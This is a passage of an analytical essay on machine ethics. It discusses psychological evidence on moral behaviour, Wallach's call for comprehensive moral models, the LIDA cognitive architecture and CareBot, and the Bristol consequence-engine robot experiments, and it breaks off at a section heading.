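Much of the evidence that moral behaviour depends on more than reasoning comes from psychology. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, cite experiments in which fairly small changes in a situation alter what people do. In one of the best known, held at Princeton in December 1970, Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at a theological seminary to walk to the building next door and record a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a robbery victim after two religious men have walked past, and others about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that he was late, that it was time to go, or that he had a few minutes to spare. In the alley between the buildings, a man sat slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

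Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help, including 63% of those with time to spare, 45% of the middle group and 10% of those in a hurry. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and several students stepped over the man on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan. Measures of the students' type of religiosity didn't predict who would help either.

The numbers are small, with only ten students in the hurried group, one of whom helped. The result about the parable is also weaker than people often suggest. Of the students who were going to speak about it, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, and a larger study might well have found a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

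The interviews afterwards are probably more useful to a robot builder than the percentages. Almost all the hurried students remembered the man and later agreed that he might have needed help, but some hadn't seen an ethical decision to make as they walked past. Others seem to have noticed the problem and kept going because the experimenter was relying on them, and they arrived looking anxious. Better moral principles might have helped the anxious students, but not the ones who never started reasoning about what to do morally. Wallach has raised the same problem for machines. According to Yale Scientific, he asked how a system would know that it was in a morally significant situation.

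A brain-imaging study supports the claim that emotion matters too. Most people say they would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most also say they wouldn't push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also sacrifice one life for five. Joshua Greene and colleagues, in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses a stronger emotional response. In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas while in a scanner. The dilemmas were "personal" moral ones, like the footbridge case, "impersonal" moral ones, such as whether to keep the money from a lost wallet, and non-moral ones, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

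During the personal dilemmas, brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active, and some areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, people took longer to call a personal violation appropriate than to call it inappropriate, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction first. For the other kinds of dilemma, they were not significantly slower to answer "appropriate".

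Nine people is a very small sample, and activity in a brain area linked to emotion is only indirect evidence of emotion, because brain areas have more than one function. Psychologists have since debated whether the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas is valid, and Greene and his colleagues themselves called it a "first cut". They concluded only that emotion influences some moral judgements, which is enough for Wallach's purposes.

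### Faculties beyond reasoning

Wallach uses the term *supra-rational* for faculties that an agent needs in addition to the ability to reason. The word may sound as if these faculties were higher than reason, but he only means that they go beyond it. The 2011 list includes:

- emotions and empathy;
- sociability;
- a theory of mind, meaning an appreciation that other people have their own beliefs, desires and intentions;
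- an understanding of what symbols mean;
- an embodied relationship with the environment;
- consciousness.

Suppose a care robot offers an elderly man his pill, and he says "Fine" and puts it in his pocket. The robot may need to read his expression, guess that he thinks it is the wrong pill, and understand that "fine" can mean "go away". An ethical theory does not supply these abilities, but the robot would need them to apply almost any theory well.

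Wallach, Franklin and Allen also claim that people and machines can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms they use for other decisions, though they allow that some kinds may need something extra. Greene's experiments fit this fairly well, because judgements about impersonal moral dilemmas resembled judgements about buses and coupons more than judgements about the footbridge dilemma.

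If the claim is right, nobody needs to build a separate moral faculty, but the project becomes much larger. Wallach and colleagues thought that a sophisticated moral machine would need at least a minimal form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a broad range of tasks, and in 2010 nobody had built one. They planned to adapt LIDA, Franklin's general model of cognition, instead of starting again. Since then, language models have acquired a wide range of abilities from training on text, without engineers designing each one. That weakens the claim that a builder has to construct every process separately, though the builder still has to find out whether those abilities work together when a robot has to act.

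### What "comprehensive" covers

The word "comprehensive" could mean at least three things in this argument. A model could include all the *faculties* behind moral judgement. It could take account of all the *considerations* that bear on a decision, including its effects on everyone. Or it could work in all *domains*, from a hospital ward to a motorway.

A machine could have one of these without the others. Software that helps a government choose the site of an airport has to account for noise, jobs, wildlife and future generations, but it never has to read facial expressions. A robot that calms people with dementia in a single care home works in one domain and may have few considerations to weigh, but it needs a lot of social skill. A rule such as "if in doubt, stop and call a person" can apply in every domain but involves almost no considerations.

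Wallach moves between these meanings. The worry about unforeseen situations is mostly about domains, the psychological evidence is about faculties, and the frame problem, which troubled the rule-based systems, is about considerations. He does connect them, since he expects the additional faculties to supply information and help pick out the essential features of a situation. That is plausible, and people do seem to ignore irrelevant facts with little effort. But the seminary students presumably had all the faculties on the list, and some of them still missed the most important fact, that the man in the alley might need help.

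### Does the model have to be human?

Wallach grants that robots don't have to simulate human moral decision-making. He thinks they might do better than people, because they needn't have our prejudices and fears and could consider more options. He points out that a robot on the footbridge might jump in front of the trolley itself. His conclusion is therefore puzzling, because if a robot can reach good decisions in its own way, it isn't obvious why its builders need a model of how humans do it.

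One reason is that human cognition is the only working example of moral decision-making, apart from some animals that show helpful social behaviour. This is a better reason to study people than to copy them. In the seminary experiment, hurry seems to have narrowed what some students noticed. A delivery robot could check for people slumped in doorways every second, however late it was running, and so help as the Samaritan did without having attention that narrows under time pressure.

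Wallach also argues that robots will work among people and will have to understand them. This is convincing, but it only supports giving the robot knowledge about human minds, much as a vet needs to know about cows. It doesn't follow that the robot's own decisions have to come from human-like emotions or habits.

The argument is stronger if the human model serves as a checklist. For each faculty people use, a designer can ask what it does and whether the robot's job requires the same function. This could reveal a missing function before the robot causes harm, and it is consistent with Wallach's concession. The human model also matters much more if the aim is to learn about people. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics*, discuss how designing artificial moral agents affects our understanding of ourselves, and a robot that reached good decisions in a way unlike ours would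 presumably be less useful for understanding people.

Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Wallach accepts that philosophers are right to separate the question of what we ought to do from the study of what influences our decisions, but he complains that their heavy emphasis on reasoning has left us with a fragmented picture of how moral decisions happen. Greene and colleagues likewise describe their conclusion as descriptive rather than prescriptive. Even if emotion fully explained why most people refuse to push the stranger, a designer would still have to decide whether a robot should push him.

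The word "satisfactory" in Wallach's conclusion is a problem, because a model of satisfactory human judgement has to leave out unsatisfactory judgements, and psychology can't determine which those are. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) reports a related criticism that hybrid models, such as the one based on LIDA, are normatively ambiguous because they combine structured rules with learning but have no coherent moral framework.

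Psychology can still be useful once a designer has a moral aim. *Situationism and Agency*, an article on experiments like the one at the seminary, argues that knowing how situations influence behaviour can help people counteract the harmful effects. A designer who knows about the hurried students can make sure that a robot keeps checking for people in trouble even when its schedule is tight. But the designer needs something other than psychology to judge that the students should have stopped.

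### Five elements of moral competence

Many robots may not need a comprehensive model at all. Wallach and colleagues say that an agent in a constrained domain won't need all of the supra-rational faculties and may need none. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), make room for such partial abilities from the start. They divide moral competence into five elements:

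- a system of norms;
- a moral vocabulary for representing those norms and talking about them;
- moral cognition and affect, meaning the ability to detect and evaluate violations, along with the feelings that may accompany this;
- moral decision-making and action;
- moral communication, such as criticising, justifying and apologising.

The list describes what ordinary people expect of one another, and Malle and Scheutz don't claim that it captures "true" moral competence. A robot might have some elements and lack others. For example, it could judge people's behaviour well enough to work as a security monitor without being fit to make its own decisions.

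Even judging behaviour is demanding. In one example, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about three-quarters of people think she did it intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt should confirm their view, because it gives her a reason, while learning that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room should reverse it. A robot that assigns blame has to make both adjustments and treat theft as worse than an honest mistake.

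Malle and Scheutz agree with Wallach that moral decisions work like other decisions, with norms to guide and constrain them, but disagree with him about emotion. They find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires it, and think a robot could respect other people's pain by carefully considering their emotional states. They do expect problems if a robot says in a flat voice that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child, because people expect some outrage. The robot may therefore have to express concern whether or not its judgement involved any.

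Other researchers have different lists. Balkenius and Canamero propose seven types of competence and want a robot's morality to begin with internal values that arise from its body. Researchers seem to agree widely that moral ability has many parts, but they don't agree much on what those parts are. Without an accepted list to check against, anyone who hopes to build a comprehensive model would find it hard to know when it was complete.

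Partial moral abilities are usually better than none, provided that people know which abilities are missing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they think it has norms and at least one of the other elements. If so, users may come to believe that a robot that talks fluently about right and wrong can also make good decisions.

A few of the seminary students show how one missing ability can undermine the others. They stopped for the man in the doorway but wouldn't leave, even after he explained that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Some had a fixed plan, such as taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength found in Christ. Darley and Batson originally called this help rigid, though they allowed that it might only be a different style of helping. A care robot that detected distress just as reliably but disregarded the person's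 reply could be worse than one that only called a nurse.

### Several moral theories in one decision

Yaacov worries more about missing considerations than missing faculties. His view, *normative moral pluralism*, is that different and even conflicting moral positions can all be acceptable in a single case, and that each can contribute something the others leave out. He objects that earlier machine-ethics systems with several theories end up choosing only one for each decision.

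In Yaacov's main example, Mr Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment, physically resists essential treatment and endangers himself and others. Concern for consequences favours sedating him at once, though this may harm him psychologically. Respect for his autonomy counts against forcing him, although the danger still requires somebody to act. Virtue ethics rules out harsh restraint, which would lack empathy and destroy trust. Yaacov thinks a care robot should combine these reasons by guiding Mr Johnson gently, reassuring him and giving him the least sedation that will relieve his distress. No single theory is likely to produce this response.

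The system that Yaacov proposes would run entirely on language models and have two layers. A universal layer would set a "moral threshold" that excludes unacceptable arguments. The system would learn this threshold from philosophical literature and from cases in which a respectable principle leads to a terrible conclusion, such as a utilitarian argument for killing one person to give their organs to five others. Within that threshold, a local layer would learn how a particular community weighs its values. A country could prioritize merit over equality, for example, but couldn't discriminate against a religious minority. The full system would deliberate slowly and train a faster model for urgent decisions.

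This addresses the complaint about normative ambiguity, because the system has a stated moral boundary. However, the boundary is hardly neutral. Yaacov has argued that it must exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, a refusal some deontologists would defend. Someone also has to select the literature from which the system learns. The proposal is a blueprint, not a working system, and it assumes that the robot has already recognised the situation as morally significant, which some of the hurried students failed to do.

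### Breadth against depth

Even a robot with every faculty and a good moral threshold would have limited time and computing power. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that this forces any finite agent to trade moral *breadth* against moral *depth*. Breadth is how many people, groups and relationships the agent represents separately. Depth is how many steps ahead it works out the consequences. They assume a cost of

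αb + βbHᵖ

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, α and β are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. The total can't exceed the agent's budget. Suppose, to take easy numbers, that all three constants are 1 and the budget is 120. An agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead. If it doubles its breadth to 20, it can look only 5 steps ahead, and at 40 it can look only 2.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model of content moderation. Two extremists on a social network influence two moderates through a fifth person, the connector. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads along the network and fades slowly. The table shows the scores for each option, with scores closer to zero being better.

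| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly cuts the link to the moderates. This is the worse choice over a longer period, since the connector's resentment reaches everybody. A moderator with too little breadth can make the same mistake. If it treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks.

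The three researchers chose the numbers in this model, and they assume that the agent knows exactly how the network behaves and what counts as a good outcome, so the example doesn't show how often real moderators make this mistake. But the agent chooses badly without faulty values or errors in calculation, so good values and careful reasoning aren't enough to ensure good choices.

Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as ways of saving effort. Utilitarianism covers many people with a simple sum. Contractualism, which asks whether anyone affected could reasonably object, suits decisions that involve few people and require looking far ahead. Virtue ethics relies on trained habits instead of looking ahead, so it suits immediate decisions. Yaacov would probably disagree, because he thinks moral conflict is part of the structure of morality and would remain even for an agent with unlimited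 resources. If Kanwal and colleagues are right, at least some moral disagreement comes from people approximating the same goal in different ways.

Their account gives some support to Wallach's critics, who prefer moral reasoning that expands with the machine's capacity. A robot that directly imitates human judgements may also inherit the limits of human thinking. But the account also implies that no model can include every moral consideration, because no agent has the resources to consider everyone affected and every consequence. An agent may not need to. In the moderation example, a simplified model with three groups (extremists, connector and moderates) still allows the best choice, because it keeps the one distinction that matters.

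Outside a made-up network, the agent has to find out which distinctions matter, which is the frame problem again. Wallach, Franklin and Allen want their agent to use whatever morally relevant information it can gather before it has to act, rather than consider everything, so its decisions depend heavily on what it attends to first.

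## How would a comprehensive model reach a decision?

Wallach, Franklin and Allen use LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) as their example of a comprehensive model. LIDA is both a theory of how people think and a design for software, and it has a specific mechanism for choosing what to attend to first. Franklin's group developed it from IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. In their 2010 paper, Wallach and colleagues explain how an agent with LIDA's design could make moral decisions, from split-second reactions to long internal arguments. They had built only parts of it, so much of their account describes what a finished agent would do.

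### Global workspace theory

LIDA follows global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Baars compares the mind to a theatre. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) explains that the audience is made up of many specialised processes working unconsciously and in parallel, while a spotlight picks out a small part of the stage. Whatever is in the spotlight becomes available to the whole audience at once.

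*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) explains the theory in terms of separate modules, for jobs such as vision and movement, that all connect to one shared workspace. A process called uptake determines which information enters the workspace. The workspace can handle only a little information at a time, and it broadcasts the result back to the modules. In a pairwise design, by contrast, modules communicate directly with one another. The shared workspace suits a comprehensive model because an engineer can add a new faculty, or swap in a better memory module, without connecting it separately to every other module.

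An agent needs a way to be selective because, as Franklin and colleagues point out in *LIDA* (2014), it has limited resources for choosing among an extremely large number of possible combinations of memories, perceptions and actions. LIDA's designers call information "conscious" when the workspace broadcasts it, without claiming that the agent experiences anything.

### One cycle, from sensing to action

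A LIDA agent repeats a cycle of sensing, attending and acting. Suppose a household robot is drying dishes when a toddler reaches for the handle of a pan. One cycle might go like this:

1. Feature detectors respond to shapes, movements and sounds, and the robot's perceptual memory recognises a child, a pan and a reaching arm.
2. These perceptions enter the workspace and cue memories, for example that the pan has been on the stove for ten minutes.
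3. Small special-purpose programs called *codelets* combine the perceptions, the memories and what is left of the previous model into a new model of the current situation.
4. This model contains too much to consider at once. *Attention codelets* each look for one kind of content and form coalitions around it, and the coalitions compete. The one about the child and the hot pan has more activation (a number for its current strength) than the one about the wet plate, so it wins.
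5. The workspace broadcasts the winning coalition to every module. The main recipient is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions. Each template has a context, an action and an expected result, with a number that estimates how likely the action is to produce that result.
6. Templates that fit the broadcast well enough become candidates, such as moving the pan or calling out. The action-selection module picks one, and the robot carries it out.

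According to the model, a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in people. Cycles overlap, so five to ten can start every second, and at the faster rate about three are in progress at any moment. Only the broadcasts and the choices of action have to happen one at a time. Wallach and colleagues cite neuroscience findings that fit these figures, but say none of the evidence is conclusive.

The choice in the last step is unconscious, even in the model's limited sense of the word. The broadcast supplies information, and action selection then picks the strongest candidate without any further discussion. The 2010 paper calls this "consciously mediated" action selection and treats it as the way people make almost all their decisions, including moral ones. It distinguishes four kinds of choice, with examples from driving:

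| Kind of choice | Example | Rough timing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Planning a route to the airport | Seconds, or much longer |
| Consciously mediated | Turning left at the right junction | Five to ten a second |
| Automatic | Making small corrections to the steering | At least as fast |
| Alarm | Braking when another car cuts in | Under 50 milliseconds |

An alarm skips most of the cycle. The signal goes from perceptual memory straight to procedural memory and then to the part of the system that controls movement, bypassing the workspace and action selection. A driver, for example, may brake before becoming aware of the danger. The speed is valuable, but the robot moves before any moral rule can be applied. If swerving away from a car would take the robot into a cyclist, its designer has to account for that when building the alarm.

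### Feelings as values

Only feelings motivate LIDA agents. The model represents each feeling as a node in the same network that represents objects and events. Each feeling is always positive or always negative, and its activation measures how strong it is at the moment. For a diver, the distress of holding a breath too long and the relief of the next breath are separate nodes. The model defines an emotion as a feeling that includes some thought, such as embarrassment at having said the wrong thing, while thirst is usually just a feeling.

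The agent's values are the links between these feelings and other things. If hitting people is strongly linked to shame, the agent has a value against hitting people, even if none of its memories contains the sentence "hitting is wrong". The link gets stronger when the agent attends to it and otherwise tends to fade.

Feelings influence the cycle at several points. They help cue memories and add activation to the coalitions they belong to. When a feeling is part of the broadcast, it makes the agent more likely to choose actions whose templates include that feeling. It can also change how the agent performs the action, as when an angry person squeezes a can of soda harder than usual. Stronger feelings increase learning up to a point, beyond which they interfere with it.

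*Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture* (Madl and Franklin, 2015) shows how an engineer could use this in a care robot. One detector would respond to quick, uncontrolled downward movement and another to cries for help. Both would activate a node for "concern". Once this node was active enough, it would enter the broadcast and lead the robot to call for emergency help.

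The same mechanism can produce prejudice. Wallach and colleagues note that an agent may automatically develop negative feelings toward anyone outside its own group, and they want explicit rules and reflection to correct this. They also wonder whether a number can do everything that a bodily feeling does, and concede that it may be simplistic to put positive and negative feelings on one scale. The scale seems the more urgent problem for an engineer. A robot with a low battery has to weigh recharging against responding to a patient who has just cried out, and a designer would have to set those weights carefully or find a safe way for the robot to learn them.

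### Copying software from the office

Deliberation usually begins when a situation seems new and no learned response fits it. LIDA bases its account of deliberation on the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described a decision as a kind of negotiation between ideas that come to mind. In LIDA, some attention codelets act as *proposers*, which bring a possible action to mind. *Objectors* bring up reasons against it, and *supporters* bring up reasons for it. A *timekeeper* measures how long a proposal has gone without an objection.

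In the paper's main example, your employer buys a licence for Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program. You get used to it at work and feel the urge to copy it onto your home computer. A proposer wins the competition for attention, and the idea of copying the program is broadcast and comes to mind. The broadcast triggers a deliberation template, which writes the proposal into the workspace and starts the timer.

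You have learned to associate copying with stealing, so the proposal cues the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An objector forms a coalition around the rule and the proposal. In a later cycle, the thought that copying would be stealing comes to mind, and this stops and resets the timer. A supporter then brings up that you would use the program for projects that benefit the company, which restarts the timer. The next objection is that you would also use it for personal projects.

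If no other objection appears before the timer runs out, the proposal goes to action selection with high activation, and you will almost certainly copy the program unless an emergency interrupts you.

An exchange like this could go on forever, so the designers included ways to end it. A codelet loses some activation each time it brings its idea to mind. The timekeeper's built-in "impatience" also shortens the timer a little at every restart. If there is a deadline, another codelet shortens the timer further as the deadline gets closer. The designers also wanted a monitoring process that could end an overlong argument by picking an option, but they hadn't implemented it.

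### Two runs with invented numbers

The 2010 paper gives no values for these activations, so the numbers below are only illustrative and simplify the model. Suppose an idea needs at least 40 points of activation to come to mind and loses 20 points each time it does. In every round, the proposal comes to mind first and starts the timer. The objection then stops the timer if it is still strong enough to come to mind.

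The proposal to copy the program begins with 100 points in both runs. In the first run, the objection is a vague worry that the company might mind, which has 60 points. In the second, it is a well-learned rule against stealing, which has 120. The table shows the points at the start of each round.

| Round | Proposal | Vague worry (first run) | Well-learned rule (second run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
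| 2 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 20, too weak | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | run over | 60 |
| 5 | 20, too weak | run over | 40 |

The vague worry stops the timer twice. In the third round the worry is too weak to come to mind, so the timer runs out and the agent copies the program. The well-learned rule stops the timer four times, and by the fifth round the proposal is too weak to come to mind. The agent doesn't copy the program, and might propose something else, such as asking the company to pay for a second licence. Wallach and colleagues expect strong objections to force the agent to find more creative proposals like this.

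Neither result depends on whether copying the program is wrong. Some licences allow an employee to install a program both at work and at home. Under such a licence, the first agent does something harmless and the second needlessly goes without the copy. If the licence forbids home use, the first agent breaks it. An agent could read the licence, and what it learned could support the proposal or count against it, but the effect would still depend on that information's activation.

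### How one decision changes the next

A rule that comes up often can turn into a habit. The agent learns something every time a rule comes to mind, and if the same rule keeps applying in similar situations, LIDA may create a node for it in perceptual memory. In the Photoshop case, the node might represent "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it". Over time it acquires links to negative feelings. When the agent next has a chance to copy a program, this node is part of what the agent perceives and inhibits the proposer, so the idea of copying doesn't come to mind.

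Acting on a permission can also become a habit. If the agent often finds that a licence covers both computers, it can learn a template for copying the program in a single cycle, but only after it has chosen to copy it through deliberation at least once.

This seems realistic, since most honest people don't have to talk themselves out of taking a colleague's wallet. But the agent may stop checking whether a habit still makes sense. If the company changed to a licence that forbids home use, an agent with the permissive habit would keep copying unless something about the situation seemed new to it.

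LIDA can also try out actions before performing them. The paper's example is an architect who has to design a house for a wooded plot while saving as many trees as possible. Before anyone cuts down a tree, the architect places rooms in an imagined floor plan, evaluates the plan by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria, and changes it. A LIDA agent would do this in its workspace over many cycles, using actions that change only its internal model. An objection to one version of the plan might lead to a small change in the next.

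After the agent acts, an *expectation codelet* looks for differences between the predicted and actual results. It brings any difference to the agent's attention, and the agent becomes more or less likely to do the same thing in similar situations. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but it detects only failed predictions. If the agent expects to copy the program without anyone noticing, and nobody notices, the codelet finds nothing to correct. Wallach and colleagues say that the mechanism can contribute to moral development when the agent's expectations include a good moral outcome, but the agent would first have to learn to include one.

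### Strong reasons and good reasons

In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues argue that this process counts as deliberation, and not just a contest between urges, when the competing elements correspond to reasons. They accept that the same mechanism could also run a contest between urges. They have a point, because in the Photoshop example the objection about personal projects is a relevant reply to the claim about work projects.

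However, the mechanism as described does not check whether a reply is any good. A supporter helps a proposal partly by giving it more time in consciousness, and a poor excuse could do this as well as a sound argument. The 2011 paper explains that a serious constraint, such as not killing, can similarly get high activation from its links to feelings such as shame or fear. So the agent will respect the constraint only if its training has attached those feelings firmly enough.

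The timer raises a separate concern, because the agent acts on the proposal when time runs out. Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure can force a decision before the agent has dealt with every objection. This is psychologically realistic and fits the seminary students who hurried past a man in distress, but an engineer doesn't have to copy it. Arkin's governor for armed robots blocks a shot unless it finds an obligation to fire, and a LIDA agent could similarly refuse dangerous actions while an objection was active. Refusing isn't always safe, for instance when a patient is choking, so the right default would have to depend on the action.

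The model's designers call it "morally neutral" and say that a LIDA agent, like a person, may act on strong impulses without considering what others need. The agent has no fixed moral rules or principles and would need experience that they compare to a young adult's moral education. The people who train the robot would therefore have to decide which values it should have.

The model is also only a partial answer to the frame problem. Wallach and colleagues imagine thousands of attention codelets searching for morally relevant information, and they like that designers can keep adding more. They suggest that nobody would have to specify in advance which considerations matter, but they also say that somebody would need to design codelets sensitive to moral information, such as facial expressions. If no codelet responds to signs of humiliation, a robot could humiliate a patient every morning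 without those signs ever competing for its attention. Franklin's group planned a form of learning that would create new attention codelets, but hadn't designed it by 2010.

LIDA lacked other important parts. The designers had postponed language until they had implemented the rest of the model, although people often use words when they weigh moral arguments in their heads. LIDA had no theory of mind and couldn't monitor its own thinking, which it would have to do to question one of its moral rules. According to the 2010 paper, nobody knew whether the approach would scale up to complicated situations.

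### CareBot

Madl and Franklin later built part of a moral decision-maker with LIDA. Their CareBot is a simulated robot that moves around a simple two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen, medicine and a power outlet. It can fetch things for patients and alert a caregiver if someone has no vital signs. The project belonged to the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI). According to OFAI's *Investigating Requirements for Context-awareness*, the researchers chose LIDA over architectures with more working parts because it was more general and gave a more plausible account of awareness.

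In one example, CareBot has just reached a patient with his food when another patient calls out. One coalition contains the patient, his closeness and the goal of feeding him. A second contains the call and the patient who made it. Madl and Franklin expect the first coalition to win, so CareBot hands over the food. If a detector had identified the call as a medical emergency, the second coalition would have had much more activation and CareBot would have gone to the other patient. LIDA agents could already make this kind of single-cycle choice.

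Madl and Franklin then suppose that the first patient is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. They suggest adding a detector for high-sugar food that activates the "concern" node, so that CareBot contacts a caregiver or doctor instead of serving the dessert. If it couldn't reach anyone, it would have to deliberate about whether to respect the patient's wishes or ask him to wait. They hadn't implemented this deliberation. IDA had been capable of a form of it, but LIDA still wasn't five years after the Photoshop example appeared.

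At this scale, it's hard to see what the architecture adds to a rule such as "ask a nurse before giving sugary food to a diabetic". A diabetic patient whose blood sugar has dropped too low may need sugar immediately, but both the detector and the rule would mistakenly send the robot to look for a human. LIDA's advantages should appear when many considerations interact, but CareBot's world was too simple to show this.

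Madl and Franklin's proposal for *moral tests* seems more useful, and it would work with other kinds of robot too. Before adding a function, developers would write tests that describe a situation and specify which outcomes are acceptable. For example, when a person falls, the robot should call for help, check for injuries and vital signs, and get an ambulance if necessary. If a developer later added an instruction to recharge when the battery is low, and the robot went to the power outlet instead of helping, it would fail this test and the developer would know to change the instruction. Legal cases and case studies in bioethics could supply more situations.

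The two also suggest running the tests while the robot is in use and switching it off if it fails any. Switching it off could be dangerous if someone were leaning on it. Such tests can only cover situations somebody has thought of, although a growing collection should at least stop developers from bringing back old mistakes.

### Where LIDA stands now

OFAI left putting CareBot into a physical robot for later. A second project, from 2013 to 2017, added spatial memory to LIDA. OFAI's *Spatial Memory and Navigation Ability in a Physically Embodied Cognitive Architecture* describes a plan to use a PR2, a humanoid robot, while the project's video shows a simulated robot exploring a virtual town. This project dealt with navigation, not moral decisions. By the time Franklin, Madl and colleagues published *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (2016), about seventy-five papers had described the model.

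The moral side seems to have developed much less. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviewed nine systems, each with a different architecture. CareBot used LIDA, and Hajdas found no reported method for evaluating it beyond the simulation itself. The nine systems had no shared benchmark and worked only in small, controlled settings, so it is hard to tell whether any of the architectures is better than the others. The review excluded neural networks and so didn't cover language models. The latest announcement on the home page of Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group is from June 2021, about a talk on using LIDA to build minds step by step. The work may have continued since then, but the page gives no sign that a finished moral agent is close.

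The idea of a shared workspace has spread to software agents that use language models. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses competition and broadcasting to monitor the health of an agent's tools. It traces the pattern to Baars and LIDA, but treats it purely as engineering. It also mentions an agent design by Romero and colleagues that combines a language model with ideas from LIDA. A language model could supply the language ability that LIDA's designers had postponed, and it could easily generate proposals and objections, but the agent would still need a way to decide between them.

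A designer also cannot assume that a trained system will use its workspace as the theory says. He and Wu (2026) tested this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* with small networks that answer questions such as "Where is the football?" One module has information about who is holding each object, and another about where each person is. The first should broadcast the holder's name, and the second should then look up that person's location.

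He and Wu replaced the message with one from a different case, chosen so that each possible use of it would produce a different answer. In the original case, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the case that supplied the new message, Bill has the football in the kitchen. After the swap, a module outputs "room" if it doesn't use the message, "kitchen" if it only passes on an answer computed elsewhere, and "hospital" if it combines Bill's name with its own information.

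Their main models, small language models whose modules can communicate only through a workspace, gave the combined answer in 97% of cases. But another workspace model made almost no use of its broadcast. Of two further models that differed only in their training data, one combined the information and the other just passed on the answer. Neither checking accuracy nor cutting the connection between modules could distinguish these last two.

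The football task doesn't involve ethics, but a care robot could fail in the same way. One module might broadcast that a patient is diabetic, while another has the information that the dessert is full of sugar. If the second module has learned in training to ignore the broadcast, the robot may still serve the dessert.

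## What did the first robots with ethical controls do in experiments?

While LIDA's moral deliberation was still only a design, engineers elsewhere were building and testing much simpler machines. The best known came from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a *consequence engine*, and a short rule for choosing between the outcomes it predicted. They tested whether the robot would go out of its way to rescue somebody. The engineers wrote the moral part of the program themselves, years before anyone used language models to direct robots.

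### Predicting a fall

To explain the idea, the three researchers imagine a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions. Before it moves, it simulates each one to predict what would happen to itself and the human. It then scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision scoring 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
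|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

A robot designed only for its own safety would turn left or stand still. Under the Bristol rule, the robot looks after itself only if the human is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human, which here means turning right and bumping into her.

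Winfield and colleagues note that this rule is close to Asimov's First Law, including the clause about inaction. They describe the robot as "minimally ethical" and don't claim that an ethicist would call it ethical. As printed, the rule has the drawback of any strict ranking. If an action would destroy the robot but lower the human's danger from 4 to 3, the robot would have to take it.

### One robot in danger

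In the laboratory, the researchers used two e-pucks, small robots designed for teaching. One, called A after Asimov, was the rescuer, and the other, H, stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A had the hole's position, but H couldn't detect it and drove straight towards it. But H steered away from obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

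Every half-second, the consequence engine took both robots' positions and headings from a motion-tracking system, simulated A's possible actions, and sent the results to A's controller. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate around 300 seconds of movement in each half-second. The researchers chose to simulate 10 seconds of movement per action, which left time for about 30 actions, set out as a grid of points A could drive to. Simulating 20 seconds per action would have left time for only 15. This resembles the trade-off between breadth and depth that Kanwal and colleagues describe, although breadth here refers to the number of options rather than the number of people.

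With 30 actions to score, the researchers needed a formula. It added two pulls, one towards A's destination and a stronger one towards any robot in imminent danger.

In the baseline trial, A travelled alone. The direct route to its destination led through the hole, but A went around the hole every time. When the researchers added H, A again succeeded in every run. In a typical run, A's engine predicted H's fall at 4 seconds, and A intercepted H at 5.6 seconds and reached its destination at 14.8 seconds. The paper doesn't say how many runs these two trials had.

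### Two robots in danger

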